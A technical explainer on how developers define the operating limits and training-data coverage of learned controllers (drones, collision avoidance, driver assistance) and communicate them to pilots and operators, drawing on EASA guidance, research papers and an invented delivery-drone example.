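# How to tell operators the operating limits and training coverage of a learned controller

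## Operating limits of a learned controller and why operators need them

A learned controller is software that steers a machine, or decides how it moves, using behaviour that its developers fitted to data or simulated practice rather than wrote as rules. Researchers use such controllers to land small drones, aviation companies are trying them for collision avoidance and for spacing aircraft on approach, and car makers build them into driver assistance. A learned controller is dependable only under the conditions for which its developers designed, trained and tested it. Its operators are the pilots, remote pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers who use it, supervise it or take over from it. Most of them did not help design, train or test it, so someone has to tell them its limits.

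### How a learned controller gets its behaviour

There are several ways to fit behaviour to data. According to the concept paper on machine learning from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, developers using supervised learning collect examples with the right answers attached. An algorithm measures the gap between the model's output and the right answer, then adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to shrink that gap. In reinforcement learning, the model practises in an environment and receives a score instead of right answers, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to favour actions that scored well.

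Landing controllers usually come from practice of the second sort or something close to it. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Land*, trained a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, to land on whatever object a user names, including moving ones. A separate vision system turns the camera picture into a coarse black-and-white mask of the target. The controller takes in the mask, the position of the target's centre in the picture, a flag for whether the target is visible, and the drone's own orientation, speed and rotation. It returns a thrust and three rotation rates. At each time step t of a simulated landing the drone earns a reward r for being close to the platform, descending at a speed that suits its height, keeping the target in view and moving smoothly. Training searches for the parameters θ that give the largest total

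J(θ) = Σ γᵗ rₜ

where the discount factor γ sets how much later steps count.

That sum covers only practice landings. Sun and colleagues trained with platforms 0.2 to 0.5 metres across, moving at 0 to 2 metres per second along lines, curves, arcs and polygons. The sum included no platform moving at 3 m/s, so nothing in training pushed the parameters towards a good response at that speed, or towards refusing to land. The controller will still produce a command at 3 m/s, because the same arithmetic runs on any mask. The command may even be good, because networks fitted to many examples tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs, which helps them cope with situations slightly different from practice. Engineers call this generalisation, and testing is needed to find out how far it extends. The controller also doesn't receive the platform's speed as an input, so it has no speed value to compare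 with 2 m/s.

The example used throughout is an invented small delivery drone that carries parcels to marked pads in gardens and on roofs. A learned controller lands it. The designers specified wind up to 10 m/s and parcels up to 2 kg. Simulated training included both extremes but seldom together, and the real test flights had no wind above 7 m/s. The operator is a remote pilot who supervises several of these drones over video and can stop any descent and land by hand.

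### Why performance can fall with no change of mode

Airliner autopilots also have operating limits, but people have written them down. eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the US rule on autopilots in large aeroplanes, requires a display of the current mode, any modes armed to engage later, and every transition and reversion. The position of a selector switch does not count as a display. When the autopilot disengages, both pilots must get a warning they can see and hear. For conventional automatic landing, EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.113 General* (2022) requires the manufacturer to list the approved limits in the flight manual, along with runway conditions such as elevation and approach slope. A companion paragraph allows higher wind limits on approaches where the pilot can check the landing by eye, provided the limits without that check are at least 25 knots of headwind, 15 of crosswind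 and 10 of tailwind.

Pilots still misread automation modes that have been documented. AeroSafety World (2008) describes mode confusion as a crew believing the system is in a different mode from the actual one, or not fully understanding what the automation does in a given mode. *Strong Gusty Crosswinds* (Rosenkrans, 2013) recounts an example from a 2008 landing at Hamburg. When an Airbus A320's left wheels touched the runway, its flight controls switched automatically from in-flight law to on-ground law, and full sidestick then produced only half of full control travel. The aircraft rolled and a wing tip hit the ground. German investigators listed the fact that this limited effect was unknown as one of the causes.

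Still, the Hamburg case involved a discrete switch, which engineers could describe and a manual could have explained. A learned controller's performance can get worse without any switch. The drone's network runs the same calculation in 12 m/s of wind as in 3, but the results are worse, and the display would correctly read "landing" both times. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026) reports that a learned policy landed a simulated rocket in 98.84% of attempts with no random weather and in 88.07% in the most severe weather band. Failures therefore rose from about 1 in 86 attempts to about 1 in 8. The policy received no direct reading of the wind and had to compensate for it using its effects on the flight.

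Conventional controllers can also degrade gradually, for instance in turbulence, so learned controllers differ from them partly in degree. But people can work out less about a learned controller's behaviour beforehand by reading its design. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that "inscrutable weights" specify a learned system's behaviour, rather than explicit instructions. Developers test these weights case by case, which is a weak way to establish that nothing is missing.

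The clearest case on the road is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that perceives the road through cameras and neural networks. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reviews nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. FSD included a function meant to detect degraded camera performance and warn the driver. In these crashes, the system did not detect the impairment or gave no alert until immediately before impact, and it had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. By Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detection function might have affected three of the nine. NHTSA has since moved to a fuller engineering analysis, so these concerns come from an open investigation, and they are about driving. A drone's remote pilot is arguably worse placed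 than those drivers, because a driver can see glare through the windscreen but a remote pilot may have only the picture from an impaired camera.

### Four boundaries that are easy to confuse

A function's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions engineers design it for. European aviation guidance uses the term for the fine-grained description of the machine-learning part, and uses "operational domain" (OD) for the conditions under which the whole system should work. In road transport, the ODD covers the whole driving feature. The ODD's boundary may depend on several parameters at once, as when the permitted wind speed falls as the parcel gets heavier. An operator who hears that a system has "limits" might think of any of four sets of conditions: the ODD, the conditions in the training data, those in which the system passed its tests, and those in which it works.

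Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, describe a hypothetical learned function for take-off whose specification does not match its use. The specification covers speeds up to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, but heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. If nobody meant to exclude these aircraft, the specification is missing a requirement, and nobody discovers the omission until an airline uses the function at Mach 0.5.

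In the same example, the function is specified for altitudes down to minus 1,300 feet, but the developers restrict the model inside it to altitudes of zero and above because there are too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on. A pilot who read only the function's specification would not know about this restriction. Training coverage is how much of the ODD, including combinations of conditions, the training data contain. It includes both completeness, whether the data cover every part of the ODD, and representativeness, whether conditions occur in the data in the proportions expected in service.

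A stated training range can make a controller's coverage look wider than it is. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a drone policy trained with mass and moments of inertia varied by only 10% either way, and a parcel can easily change a small drone's mass by more than that. The paper was not about deliveries, so this is not a flaw in the work, but an operator who added a parcel would see no sign that the drone had left its training range. Coverage can also be poor at the edges of the range. Developers commonly draw simulated conditions at random, and *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (2026) notes that this frequently fails to expose a controller to the worst cases at the boundary. Part of the reason is that extreme conditions rarely coincide. If wind, weight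 and platform motion vary independently and evenly, all three fall in their top tenth in only one practice landing out of a thousand.

The conditions in which a controller has been tested set another limit, often a much tighter one. *WaveLander* (2026) presents a learned controller for landing drones on platforms that move with the waves. Its representative outdoor test took place in wind of about 10 knots, gusting to 18, with waves of 0.8 to 0.9 metres. The controller might cope with harsher conditions, but nobody has shown that it does, and large-scale trials in other sea states remain future work.

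A system's working range can extend beyond its training data or fall short of it. The quadrotor policy in *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took off from a slope, a situation its simulated training did not explicitly include. Kaakai and colleagues describe the opposite case, a take-off function with two listed parameters, altitude and Mach number. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same true airspeed corresponds to a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model then responds wrongly, and in their figures it gives a response at Mach 0.3 that is suited to Mach 0.225. Both listed parameters are within range, but the error comes from temperature, which was not listed. Engineers call an input unlike the training data out-of-distribution, even if every measured parameter is inside the operational design domain (ODD). Automatic monitoring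 may miss this kind of input, because a monitor could detect the temperature only if it were one of its parameters, and in that case the designers would already have put it in the ODD.

For the invented drone, the four boundaries and the mistakes they invite might look like this:

| Boundary | The delivery drone | What the remote pilot may wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Specified | Wind to 10 m/s, parcels to 2 kg | Someone has landed a 2 kg parcel in 10 m/s |
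| In the training data | Both full ranges, seldom both extremes together | Every combination got the same practice |
| Passed in tests | Real flights in wind up to 7 m/s | 6 m/s is safe with any parcel, or 8 m/s is forbidden |
| Works in fact | Known only roughly; success declines as wind and weight rise together | There is one wind speed at which it stops working |

Pilots make mistakes of this kind even with a single number and a conventional aircraft. Flight manuals commonly give a maximum demonstrated crosswind. The US Federal Aviation Administration explains in a leaflet for pilots (FAA 2022) that this is "not a limitation" but the strongest crosswind met during certification flights. After the Hamburg wing strike, investigators surveyed 81 pilots from five airlines, and Rosenkrans reports that about half read the figure as a guide and half as a limit. The captain at Hamburg had not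 taken it for a limit. The demonstrated value was 33 knots gusting to 38, the tower reported gusts of 47 knots, and the manual presented the value as an operating limitation without defining the term. Airlines often make the value a limit themselves. Of 36 operators that answered a Dutch survey, 82.9% used their crosswind values as hard limits.

A demonstrated value does not guarantee safety below it, either. In the Dutch analysis, more than half of the crosswind-related occurrences examined for several aircraft types happened in less wind than the manufacturer had demonstrated. Most landings take place in light winds, so this does not mean that light crosswinds are more dangerous than strong ones. But it does mean that failures can still happen inside the tested range after a passed test, from poor technique among other causes.

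Regulators have responded mostly by asking for clearer labels. EASA's *Aeroplane Operations in Crosswind Conditions* (2014) urged manufacturers to state whether a demonstrated value includes gusts. A May 2026 FAA circular on landing systems puts the wind values used in the statistical analysis in the manual's limitations section and the "Demonstrated Wind Component(s)" under normal operations. A learned controller has more boundaries to label, and they involve combinations of parameters, so confusion seems at least as likely as it was with crosswind.

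### What operators need the information for

The remote pilot first uses this information before take-off, to decide whether to engage the controller at all. Suppose the forecast wind is 9 m/s and the parcel weighs 1.8 kg. The specification permits the flight, but the training data and the test record are both reasons to land by hand or to wait. The pilot has minutes to think about this, so the information can be fairly detailed.

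During the flight, the pilot can use the same knowledge to anticipate trouble. Someone supervising five drones cannot watch five descents closely, and should be watching the heavy one on the windy roof. EASA says one reason to give end users explanations is to help people anticipate an AI system's behaviour. Hendrycks and colleagues write that people who cannot tell when to trust a system and when to override it may defer to it too much. The goal is calibrated reliance, which means relying on the system where it works and not where it fails. Distrusting the controller everywhere also misses that goal, because a pilot who lands every drone by hand gets no benefit from it and may land worse.

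Taking over is the hardest case because the operator has so little time. In the descent profile that Sun and colleagues rewarded, speed peaks at half a metre per second, so a drone four metres above its pad has at least eight seconds left. In that time the remote pilot has to notice a signal, find the right video feed, work out what is wrong and act. An ODD monitor checks during operation whether conditions are still inside the ODD. It can help only if it detects the ODD exit, the moment when conditions leave the ODD, early enough for the pilot to act. The system can then issue a takeover request, a signal asking the operator to resume control. It also needs a fallback, such as climbing and hovering, for when it cannot continue and nobody responds. Timing is also central to the Tesla investigation. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to the company in July, NHTSA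 asked for more material on whether FSD may fail to alert drivers "with sufficient time to respond".

To meet these needs, developers first define the operating conditions, then measure how well the training data cover them, and then build the means to detect when the system leaves them. They must complete these steps before they can reliably provide operators with an explanation of the limits before use, a display of the remaining margin during operation, and a signal, with a handover, when conditions cross a limit. Finally, they test whether operators who received all this predict the system's behaviour near its limits better than operators who did not. Most experiments with people so far concern driving, many of them with conventional automation, so their results may not carry over to a learned controller in an aircraft.

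## Defining the operating conditions

Engineers have to write down a landing controller's limits before anyone can tell a remote pilot what they are. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, gives a procedure for doing this in European aviation. The procedure begins with what people will do with the system and ends with the data that reach the learned part. Road engineers have an older method, and two research papers from 2026 try to fill in steps that EASA left open. Any of these methods can produce a definition that looks complete but lacks something the operator needs.

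### EASA's three steps

EASA addresses its objectives to the applicant, the company that wants approval for a system. The applicant first lists the end users, their roles and expected expertise, and the tasks each performs with the system. Under Objective CO-04, the applicant then writes a concept of operations, which describes how people will use the system, which tasks fall to the human and which to the machine, and what limitations and assumptions apply. It should contain scenarios, including some in which the system is not performing as expected. In one scenario for the delivery drone, a gust could push the aircraft sideways while it is four metres above a roof and the remote pilot is watching another video feed. The designers then have to decide whether they are relying on the pilot to notice.

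CO-04 also covers the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. Aviation engineers already record operating conditions, but EASA thinks they don't do so formally enough for machine learning, where the definition of those conditions also determines which data developers must collect. The OD includes weather and geography, and should also record dependencies between parameters.

The drone's original limits, 10 m/s of wind and 2 kg of payload, contain no dependency. Suppose simulated landings turn out badly when wind and weight are both high, and the designers replace the single wind limit with two rules for wind speed w and parcel mass m:

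w ≤ 10 for parcels up to 1 kg

w ≤ 10 − 4(m − 1) for parcels between 1 and 2 kg

The new specification limits wind to 6.8 m/s for a 1.8 kg parcel, so it prohibits a flight in 9 m/s wind that the old specification permitted. A remote pilot who remembers only "10 m/s and 2 kg" would still launch the drone.

The third step moves from the whole system to its learned part, which EASA calls the AI/ML constituent. Under objective DA-03, the applicant lists the parameters of that part's operational design domain (ODD) and traces them to OD parameters where a match exists. Often there is no match. For example, a camera-based controller receives pixels, so its ODD may need ranges for brightness, contrast or blur from vibration, which weather forecasts don't include.

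Other conditions are hard to express as numbers. EASA expects applicants to define some of them in words, especially in computer vision, and gives weather conditions, the period of the year and the structure of the airspace as examples. The delivery drone lands on "marked pads", and somebody has to decide whether a pad half covered in leaves still counts as marked. If the remote pilot counts it as marked but the people who choose the training pictures don't, the pilot will send drones to pads that the developers meant to exclude.

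EASA's objective DA-07 calls for specialists in the surrounding system and in the learned part to review whether the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete, including the conditions defined in words. Reviewers can catch a wrong number more easily than a missing parameter, which they have to think of themselves. For example, the definition of the take-off function that Kaakai and colleagues describe omitted temperature, and experts who all pictured the same climate could easily have approved it.

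### When the learned part has different limits from the whole system

An ODD range may be narrower than the matching OD range. EASA's example is a learned part with stricter weather limits than the system around it, because it meets the performance requirements only in better weather. The rest of the system must then handle the difference, perhaps by switching to a conventional function or handing the task to a person. Under a further objective, DA-08, the applicant must pass such derived requirements back to the engineers and safety assessors of the whole system. If they decide to hand the task to a person, someone still has to add the narrower range to the pilot's instructions.

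In exceptional cases, an ODD range may be wider than the OD range to improve the model's performance. If the drone's developers trained the controller only in winds up to 10 m/s, it would have no practice above that limit. They therefore set the ODD's wind range at 0 to 12 m/s and also simulate winds between 10 and 12 m/s. The remote pilot's limit stays at 10 m/s. Nobody has checked the motors, battery or parcel latch at 12 m/s, and a pilot who found that figure in a technical document could think flying in such winds was permitted. Operators need the stricter of the two limits for each condition, which will not always come from the same document.

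Applicants define the ODD iteratively, and EASA allows them to stop once the model meets certain performance requirements. This is practical, but it also lets a developer meet those requirements by shrinking the ODD instead of improving the model. If the drone lands badly at dusk, removing dusk from the ODD immediately raises the measured success rate, but the remote pilot then has to land by hand at dusk or not fly.

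### How road engineers write the same thing down

The term ODD comes from road transport, where its meaning is closer to EASA's OD. The usual source for the road definition is SAE J3016, which also defines the levels of driving automation. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) paraphrases it as the specific conditions, such as environmental, geographic and time-of-day restrictions, under which an automated driving system should function.

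A second standard, ISO 34503, supplies a taxonomy, which is an ordered list of the things a definition should mention. It has three top-level groups: scenery, meaning whatever stays in place; environmental conditions, such as weather and connectivity; and dynamic elements, meaning other road users and the vehicle itself. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, adapt its table format for aircraft. An invented motorway-driving feature could have these entries:

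| Top-level attribute | Sub-attribute | Qualifier | Attribute | Value | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Include | Road type | Motorway | – |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Exclude | Snowfall | Any | – |
| Dynamic elements | Own vehicle | Include | Speed | 0 to 130 | km/h |

"Include" means the system can function under that condition, in every combination with the other included values. "Exclude" means that nobody may use the system under that condition, or that it must switch off. Anything missing from the table is assumed to have no effect on the system, and the developers are supposed to validate that assumption afterwards.

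Engineers, regulators, operators and computers can all read such a table, which helps anyone who has to explain limits. But the rule about combinations means that the table can only give each parameter a fixed range, and the drone's revised wind limit depends on parcel weight. The table would have to list wind from 0 to 10 m/s and parcels from 0 to 2 kg. The revised rule excludes the worst tenth of that area, where the heaviest parcels are carried in the strongest winds. Werner and colleagues acknowledge that their own version cannot express conditional limits or conditions that change over time. EASA asks for dependencies between parameters, so a developer who adopts the table has to record them somewhere else, and an operator who receives only the table will not see them.

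The assumption about missing entries carries a different risk, because a reader cannot tell whether the developers tested an omitted condition and found no effect or never considered it.

### Scenarios and data points

Automated-driving engineers usually turn an operational design domain (ODD) into test scenarios. Christensen and colleagues give the example of driving at night in rain, which becomes a time between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. with rainfall and cloud cover above zero. Engineers then pick specific starting values within those ranges and run a test.

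Kaakai and colleagues start from the data instead. They describe an ODD as a region in a space with one dimension per parameter. Some parameters describe the environment and others the aircraft's own state, such as its speed. A third group describes the health of the system, for instance whether the function should still work after a sensor has failed. Every set of conditions is a point in this space, and its category depends on where it lies. With the drone's ODD of 0 to 12 m/s and 0 to 2 kg, the categories look like this:

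- Nominal data lie in the interior, such as 5 m/s with a 1 kg parcel.
- An edge case has exactly one parameter at its extreme, such as 12 m/s with 1 kg.
- A corner case has several there at once, such as 12 m/s with 2 kg. Some corners cannot occur. In the take-off example, one corner is a standing start at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways.
- Outliers lie outside, such as 14 m/s.
- Inliers are errors that end up inside. A scaling mistake could turn a record from 20,000 feet into one from 2,000 feet, where it looks like an ordinary take-off.
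- Novelties count as inside only because the list lacks a parameter, such as temperature for the take-off function. For the drone, a glass roof that mirrors its own lights might be one.

The same conditions can fall into different categories depending on whether the drone's limits or the controller's apply. Landing in a 10 m/s wind is an edge case for the whole drone but nominal for the controller, which was trained in winds of up to 12 m/s. Two engineers could therefore disagree about whether a landing was "at the limit" and both be right, which is a good reason to specify in an operator's manual which limit is meant.

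EASA's guidance on DA-03 names the same categories. They help developers because each calls for a different remedy. Developers can catch inliers by comparing independent measurements, while corner cases need their own tests. Developers cannot use the categories to identify a novelty in advance. They recognise one during testing, during a review of the ODD or after something goes wrong in service, and then add the missing parameter. Kaakai and colleagues also say that validating their approach depends largely on agreement within an industry committee.

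Scenarios are less useful for checking training data, because they can leave large gaps between them, but they are probably better for talking to operators. A remote pilot can picture "a heavy parcel on an exposed roof at dusk" and recognise it when it happens, which they can't do with a point in a five-dimensional space.

### A worked case from collision avoidance

Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built their framework because EASA sets objectives without specifying how to meet them. They tried it on PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. PYCASX imitates ACAS X, which looks up its advice in precalculated tables. Those tables are hard to fit on certified aircraft computers, so PYCASX compresses them with neural networks, one for advice on climbing or descending and another for advice on turning. The pilot decides whether the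 manoeuvre is safe and then flies it, so PYCASX is a learned decision function that doesn't control the aircraft directly.

The OD for the whole system includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots and climb or descent rates up to 5,000 feet per minute. It covers only aeroplanes and excludes adverse weather. The team then asked whether each entry mattered to the network in question. The vertical network needs only the difference in altitude between the two aircraft, not the absolute altitude, so its ODD contains a relative altitude of up to 10,000 feet either way. Two aircraft close that distance in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in the ODD, if one climbs and the other descends at the maximum rate. The team kept the flight rules (visual or instrument) because they influence how pilots fly and therefore which encounters appear in the data.

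The ODD tables have two columns that the OD table lacks. One lists the sensor that supplies each value, and the other gives the expected distribution of values, which developers need to check whether the training data are representative. The distribution column is still empty except for constants, because the team must collect the data first. The team judged that the framework fully met eight of the eleven EASA requirements it addressed and partly met the other three.

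The ODD for the turning network is more detailed than earlier attempts. It has 16 attributes, while a definition of the same task from MLEAP, a European research project on approving machine learning, has six. The MLEAP list does not include aircraft type, so training data containing helicopters could still meet its definition.

But two of the 16 attributes are unrealistic. The ODD sets the pilot's reaction time at exactly zero seconds and assumes that satellite positioning has no error. The zero follows earlier research, and Werner and colleagues note that the system can give its advice early enough only if the designers account for the pilot's delay. Read literally, though, this ODD excludes every flight with a human pilot. At the maximum closing rate, a pilot who takes five seconds to respond loses more than 800 feet of vertical distance. The airline would not learn about the zero-second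 assumption from the OD, where the entry for the pilot reads only "Pilot, Remote Pilot". Operators especially need to know what is assumed about them, but this assumption appears only in the tables for the learned parts.

PYCASX is also an easy case in that its networks receive only a handful of numbers, such as distance, speed and angle. A landing controller with a camera receives thousands of pixels, and developers often cannot tell which patterns in them affect the network's output. Werner and colleagues recommend trying the framework on a task that depends more on data and that existing standards do not cover.

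### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Christensen and colleagues, also at DLR, reverse the order. They start from recorded conditions and calculate the ODD from them, with no expert drawing the boundary. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes an anchor point with a bell-shaped function around it:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ (x − xᵢ)ᵀ Σᵢ⁻¹ (x − xᵢ))

The function equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. The matrix Σᵢ sets how fast it falls, and the method calculates it from the gaps between neighbouring anchors, so that an isolated record has only a small influence. A second formula combines all the anchors:

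α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Suppose a new combination of wind and parcel weight scores 0.6 for one recorded landing, 0.6 for another and almost zero for the rest. The combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The condition counts as inside the ODD if this score reaches a threshold. The developers hold back some valid records and use them to set the threshold so that no more than a stated share of similar records, say 10%, would fall outside.

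The boundary can therefore follow any shape, including the drone's sloping wind limit. One test removed a region from the collision-avoidance data to check whether the method would exclude it. A convex hull, the simplest alternative, is like a skin stretched tightly around all the points, and it wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the missing region. The new method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when given the region's points as counterexamples.

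On the full data, with 622,110 anchors for the vertical network and 385,925 for the horizontal one, more than 99% of the test points that the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But with the threshold set for 10% false exclusions, it accepted only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical network and 46% for the horizontal one. The 10% target holds for conditions like those in the recorded data, which did not cover large parts of the ODD. Rejecting valid points is safer than accepting invalid ones, but an operator who relied on such a boundary would have to do without the system in many conditions where it may work.

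A more basic limitation is that the method maps where data exist, not which conditions are safe. Christensen and colleagues note that the ODD therefore includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and leaves out safe ones that don't. If the drone's developers used all their simulated landings as anchors without first labelling the failed ones as counterexamples, 10 m/s with a 2 kg parcel would be inside the ODD even if the drone had tipped over every time. If they used only real test flights, the boundary would lie close to 7 m/s.

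The settings matter more as the number of parameters grows and the data become sparse. In a five-dimensional test at one fixed threshold, the calculated region overlapped with the true one by at most 3% under the default width rule and by up to 59% under another. The paper therefore recommends calibrating the threshold, and it presents the method as a supplement to expert judgement. It does not test the method with wrongly labelled records, or in service conditions that differ from those during development.

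The limits are also harder to explain, because no manual can describe a boundary built from 600,000 overlapping curves. A remote pilot could enter the forecast and the parcel's weight and get a score, but a score of 0.84 would mean only that similar conditions are on record. The pilot could easily misread it as an 84% chance of a good landing.

### What the remote pilot can observe

Here is a fuller definition for the delivery drone, assuming that the controller finds its pad by camera. All the figures are invented.

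| Condition | Whole drone (OD) | Learned controller (ODD) | What the remote pilot can find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 0 to 2 kg | 0 to 2 kg, with the centre of mass within 3 cm of the middle | The weight, but not whether the contents have shifted |
| Wind | 0 to 10 m/s | 0 to 12 m/s | The forecast and nearby measurements, but not the gusts at the roof's edge |
| Light | Daylight | Average picture brightness of 60 to 200 on a scale of 0 to 255 | The time of sunset, but not the brightness value |
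| Visibility | At least 1 km | Pad at least 40 brightness steps lighter or darker than its surroundings | The weather report, and a rough impression from the video |
| Blur | Not listed | Up to 3 pixels | Nothing directly |

Payload is the easiest condition to turn into a limit operators can check, because they can weigh the parcel, and a packing rule can keep its contents in place. A wind limit means little unless the designers say where and over what period to measure the wind. Forecasts usually give an average at ten metres above open ground, but a drone flying beside a chimney meets individual gusts. The instructions should therefore name the source of the wind figure and allow a margin for gusts, or two pilots will apply the same limit differently.

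The ODD describes light and visibility using quantities that only the drone's computer can measure. Engineers could convert the brightness range into permitted flying hours, such as from half an hour after sunrise until half an hour before sunset, after checking those hours against flights in various seasons. This rule will be stricter than necessary on some days and too permissive under a dark storm cloud.

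Blur has no OD entry at all, yet it may be the limit that the drone reaches first. When the drone rotates during an exposure, the picture smears by roughly

b = f × ω × t

where b is the smear in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels, ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and t is the exposure time in seconds. Take f as 800. In bright sun the camera might need 1/200 of a second, and the smear stays within 3 pixels up to a rotation rate of 0.75 radians per second, or about 43 degrees per second. Near sunset it might need 1/50 of a second, and the permissible rate drops to about 11 degrees per second. Gusts make the drone rotate, so it tolerates much less gusty air in the evening than at noon, even though the OD gives one wind limit for the whole day.

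No remote pilot could work this out from the five separate ranges. The designers would have to use flight records to relate gust strength to rotation, then publish a rule such as a lower wind limit for the last hour of daylight. The rule would prevent some landings that would have gone well, but a pilot could apply it with a forecast and a clock.

### Where the rules stand

This drone would fall outside Issue 2. The paper covers supervised and unsupervised learning but not reinforcement learning, although its chapter on the concept of operations and the OD is meant for every kind of learning. It also goes no higher than EASA's Level 2, where the human can intervene in every decision. EASA's examples of the next level include a person who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's operation after an alert, which is close to the remote pilot's job here.

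EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 to the guidance. Even the published Issue 2 describes its suggested ways of meeting the objectives as neither definitive nor detailed.

EASA is developing the rules themselves separately. On 10 November 2025, it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at a Spanish flight school lists the operational domain among the proposal's main subjects. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, so a lightly supervised fleet would probably have to wait for later rules. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal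 on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) says the agency planned a second proposal for 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that this second proposal, which will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation, was still to come. Ryan also reported that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had yet to publish its responses.

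EASA wants industry standards to define ODD parameters. In February, Werner and colleagues expected the relevant standard, ED-324/ARP6983, to appear during 2026. EASA (2026) has suggested questions that aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific can already put to applicants, including where the boundaries of the operational domain lie and "What should the system not be used for?"

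## Measuring how well the training data cover those conditions

Once engineers have defined the operational design domain (ODD), they can check whether the training data are complete and representative. Complete data cover every part of the ODD, and representative data contain conditions in the same proportions as in service. Data can have one property without the other. Suppose nine in ten of the delivery drone's real landings are in light wind and one in ten in strong wind. A training set split evenly between the two is complete but not representative, because strong wind has five times its real share. Data from 200 ordinary deliveries might be roughly representative but include no landing in strong wind at dusk, because such landings are rare.

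Developers often overrepresent hard conditions in training data on purpose, to give a controller more practice in them. An average success rate calculated from such data can misstate how well the controller will perform in service. Suppose a drone succeeds in 99% of landings in light wind and 80% in strong wind. It scores 89.5% on data split evenly between the two, but would score 97.1% in service if 10% of landings were in strong wind. If the data were calmer than the real weather, the remote pilot would hear a success rate that was too high.

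### Counting cells

The most direct check of completeness is a count, which EASA includes among the methods it anticipates for its data objective DM-07. Engineers split each parameter's range into bins, and every combination of bins forms a cell. EASA leaves the width of the bins to the developer, who should choose it according to how finely each parameter matters. In the simplest version, one data point is enough to cover a cell:

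coverage = cells with at least one data point ÷ all cells in the ODD

For the drone, take six bins for wind, five for light, four for visibility (how clearly the pad stands out in the picture) and five for payload. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 5 = 600 cells. The developers have 40,000 simulated landings, and each counts once, under the conditions at its start. By wind and light, the invented totals are:

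| Wind (m/s) | Darkest | Dark | Medium | Bright | Brightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 900 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,100 | 1,600 |
| 2–4 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 1,800 |
| 4–6 | 900 | 1,400 | 2,100 | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| 6–8 | 700 | 1,100 | 1,800 | 2,000 | 1,400 |
| 8–10 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,100 |
| 10–12 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 800 |

Two squares are empty, perhaps because all the simulated storms happened around midday. A developer who checks one parameter at a time will miss these gaps, because every row and every column contains thousands of landings. Each square stands for 20 cells (four levels of visibility times five of payload), so 40 cells hold no data. If every other cell holds at least one landing, coverage is 560 ÷ 600, or 93.3%.

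The developers can close the gap by simulating 30 landings for each empty cell, which would take 1,200 more simulations, only 3% of what they already have. EASA also mentions altering existing data, such as by rotating or cropping pictures, and adding synthetic data from models or virtual sensors. Some shortcuts would fill the cells without teaching the controller much. For example, darkened pictures from windy midday landings would lack the motion blur that longer exposures cause near sunset.

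The designers can instead shrink the ODD by lowering the controller's wind limit in the two darkest light levels from 12 to 10 m/s. This removes the 40 empty cells, so coverage rises to 560 out of 560 without any new landings. Doing this is honest as long as the designers tell the operator. The remote pilot's limit was already 10 m/s, and the band from 10 to 12 m/s gave the controller practice for gusts above that limit. The change removes this margin in poor light. To keep it, the designers would have to tell the pilot to stop at 8 m/s in those conditions.

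### When there are too many cells

The number of cells grows to 600 × 10⁴, or 6 million, if we add four more parameters, such as blur, the sun's angle, the parcel's centre of mass and the drone's speed at the start of the descent, and divide each into ten bins. The 40,000 landings would fill only 0.67% of those cells even if no two landings shared one.

Checking pairs of parameters requires far less data. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) interprets another EASA objective, LM-16, as anticipating this kind of check. The drone's eight parameters form 28 pairs, with 1,549 combinations of bins in total, which 40,000 landings could easily fill. Checking pairs would reveal the missing landings in strong wind and poor light, but it could miss a gap that appears only when three conditions occur together,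 such as strong wind, poor light and a heavy parcel.

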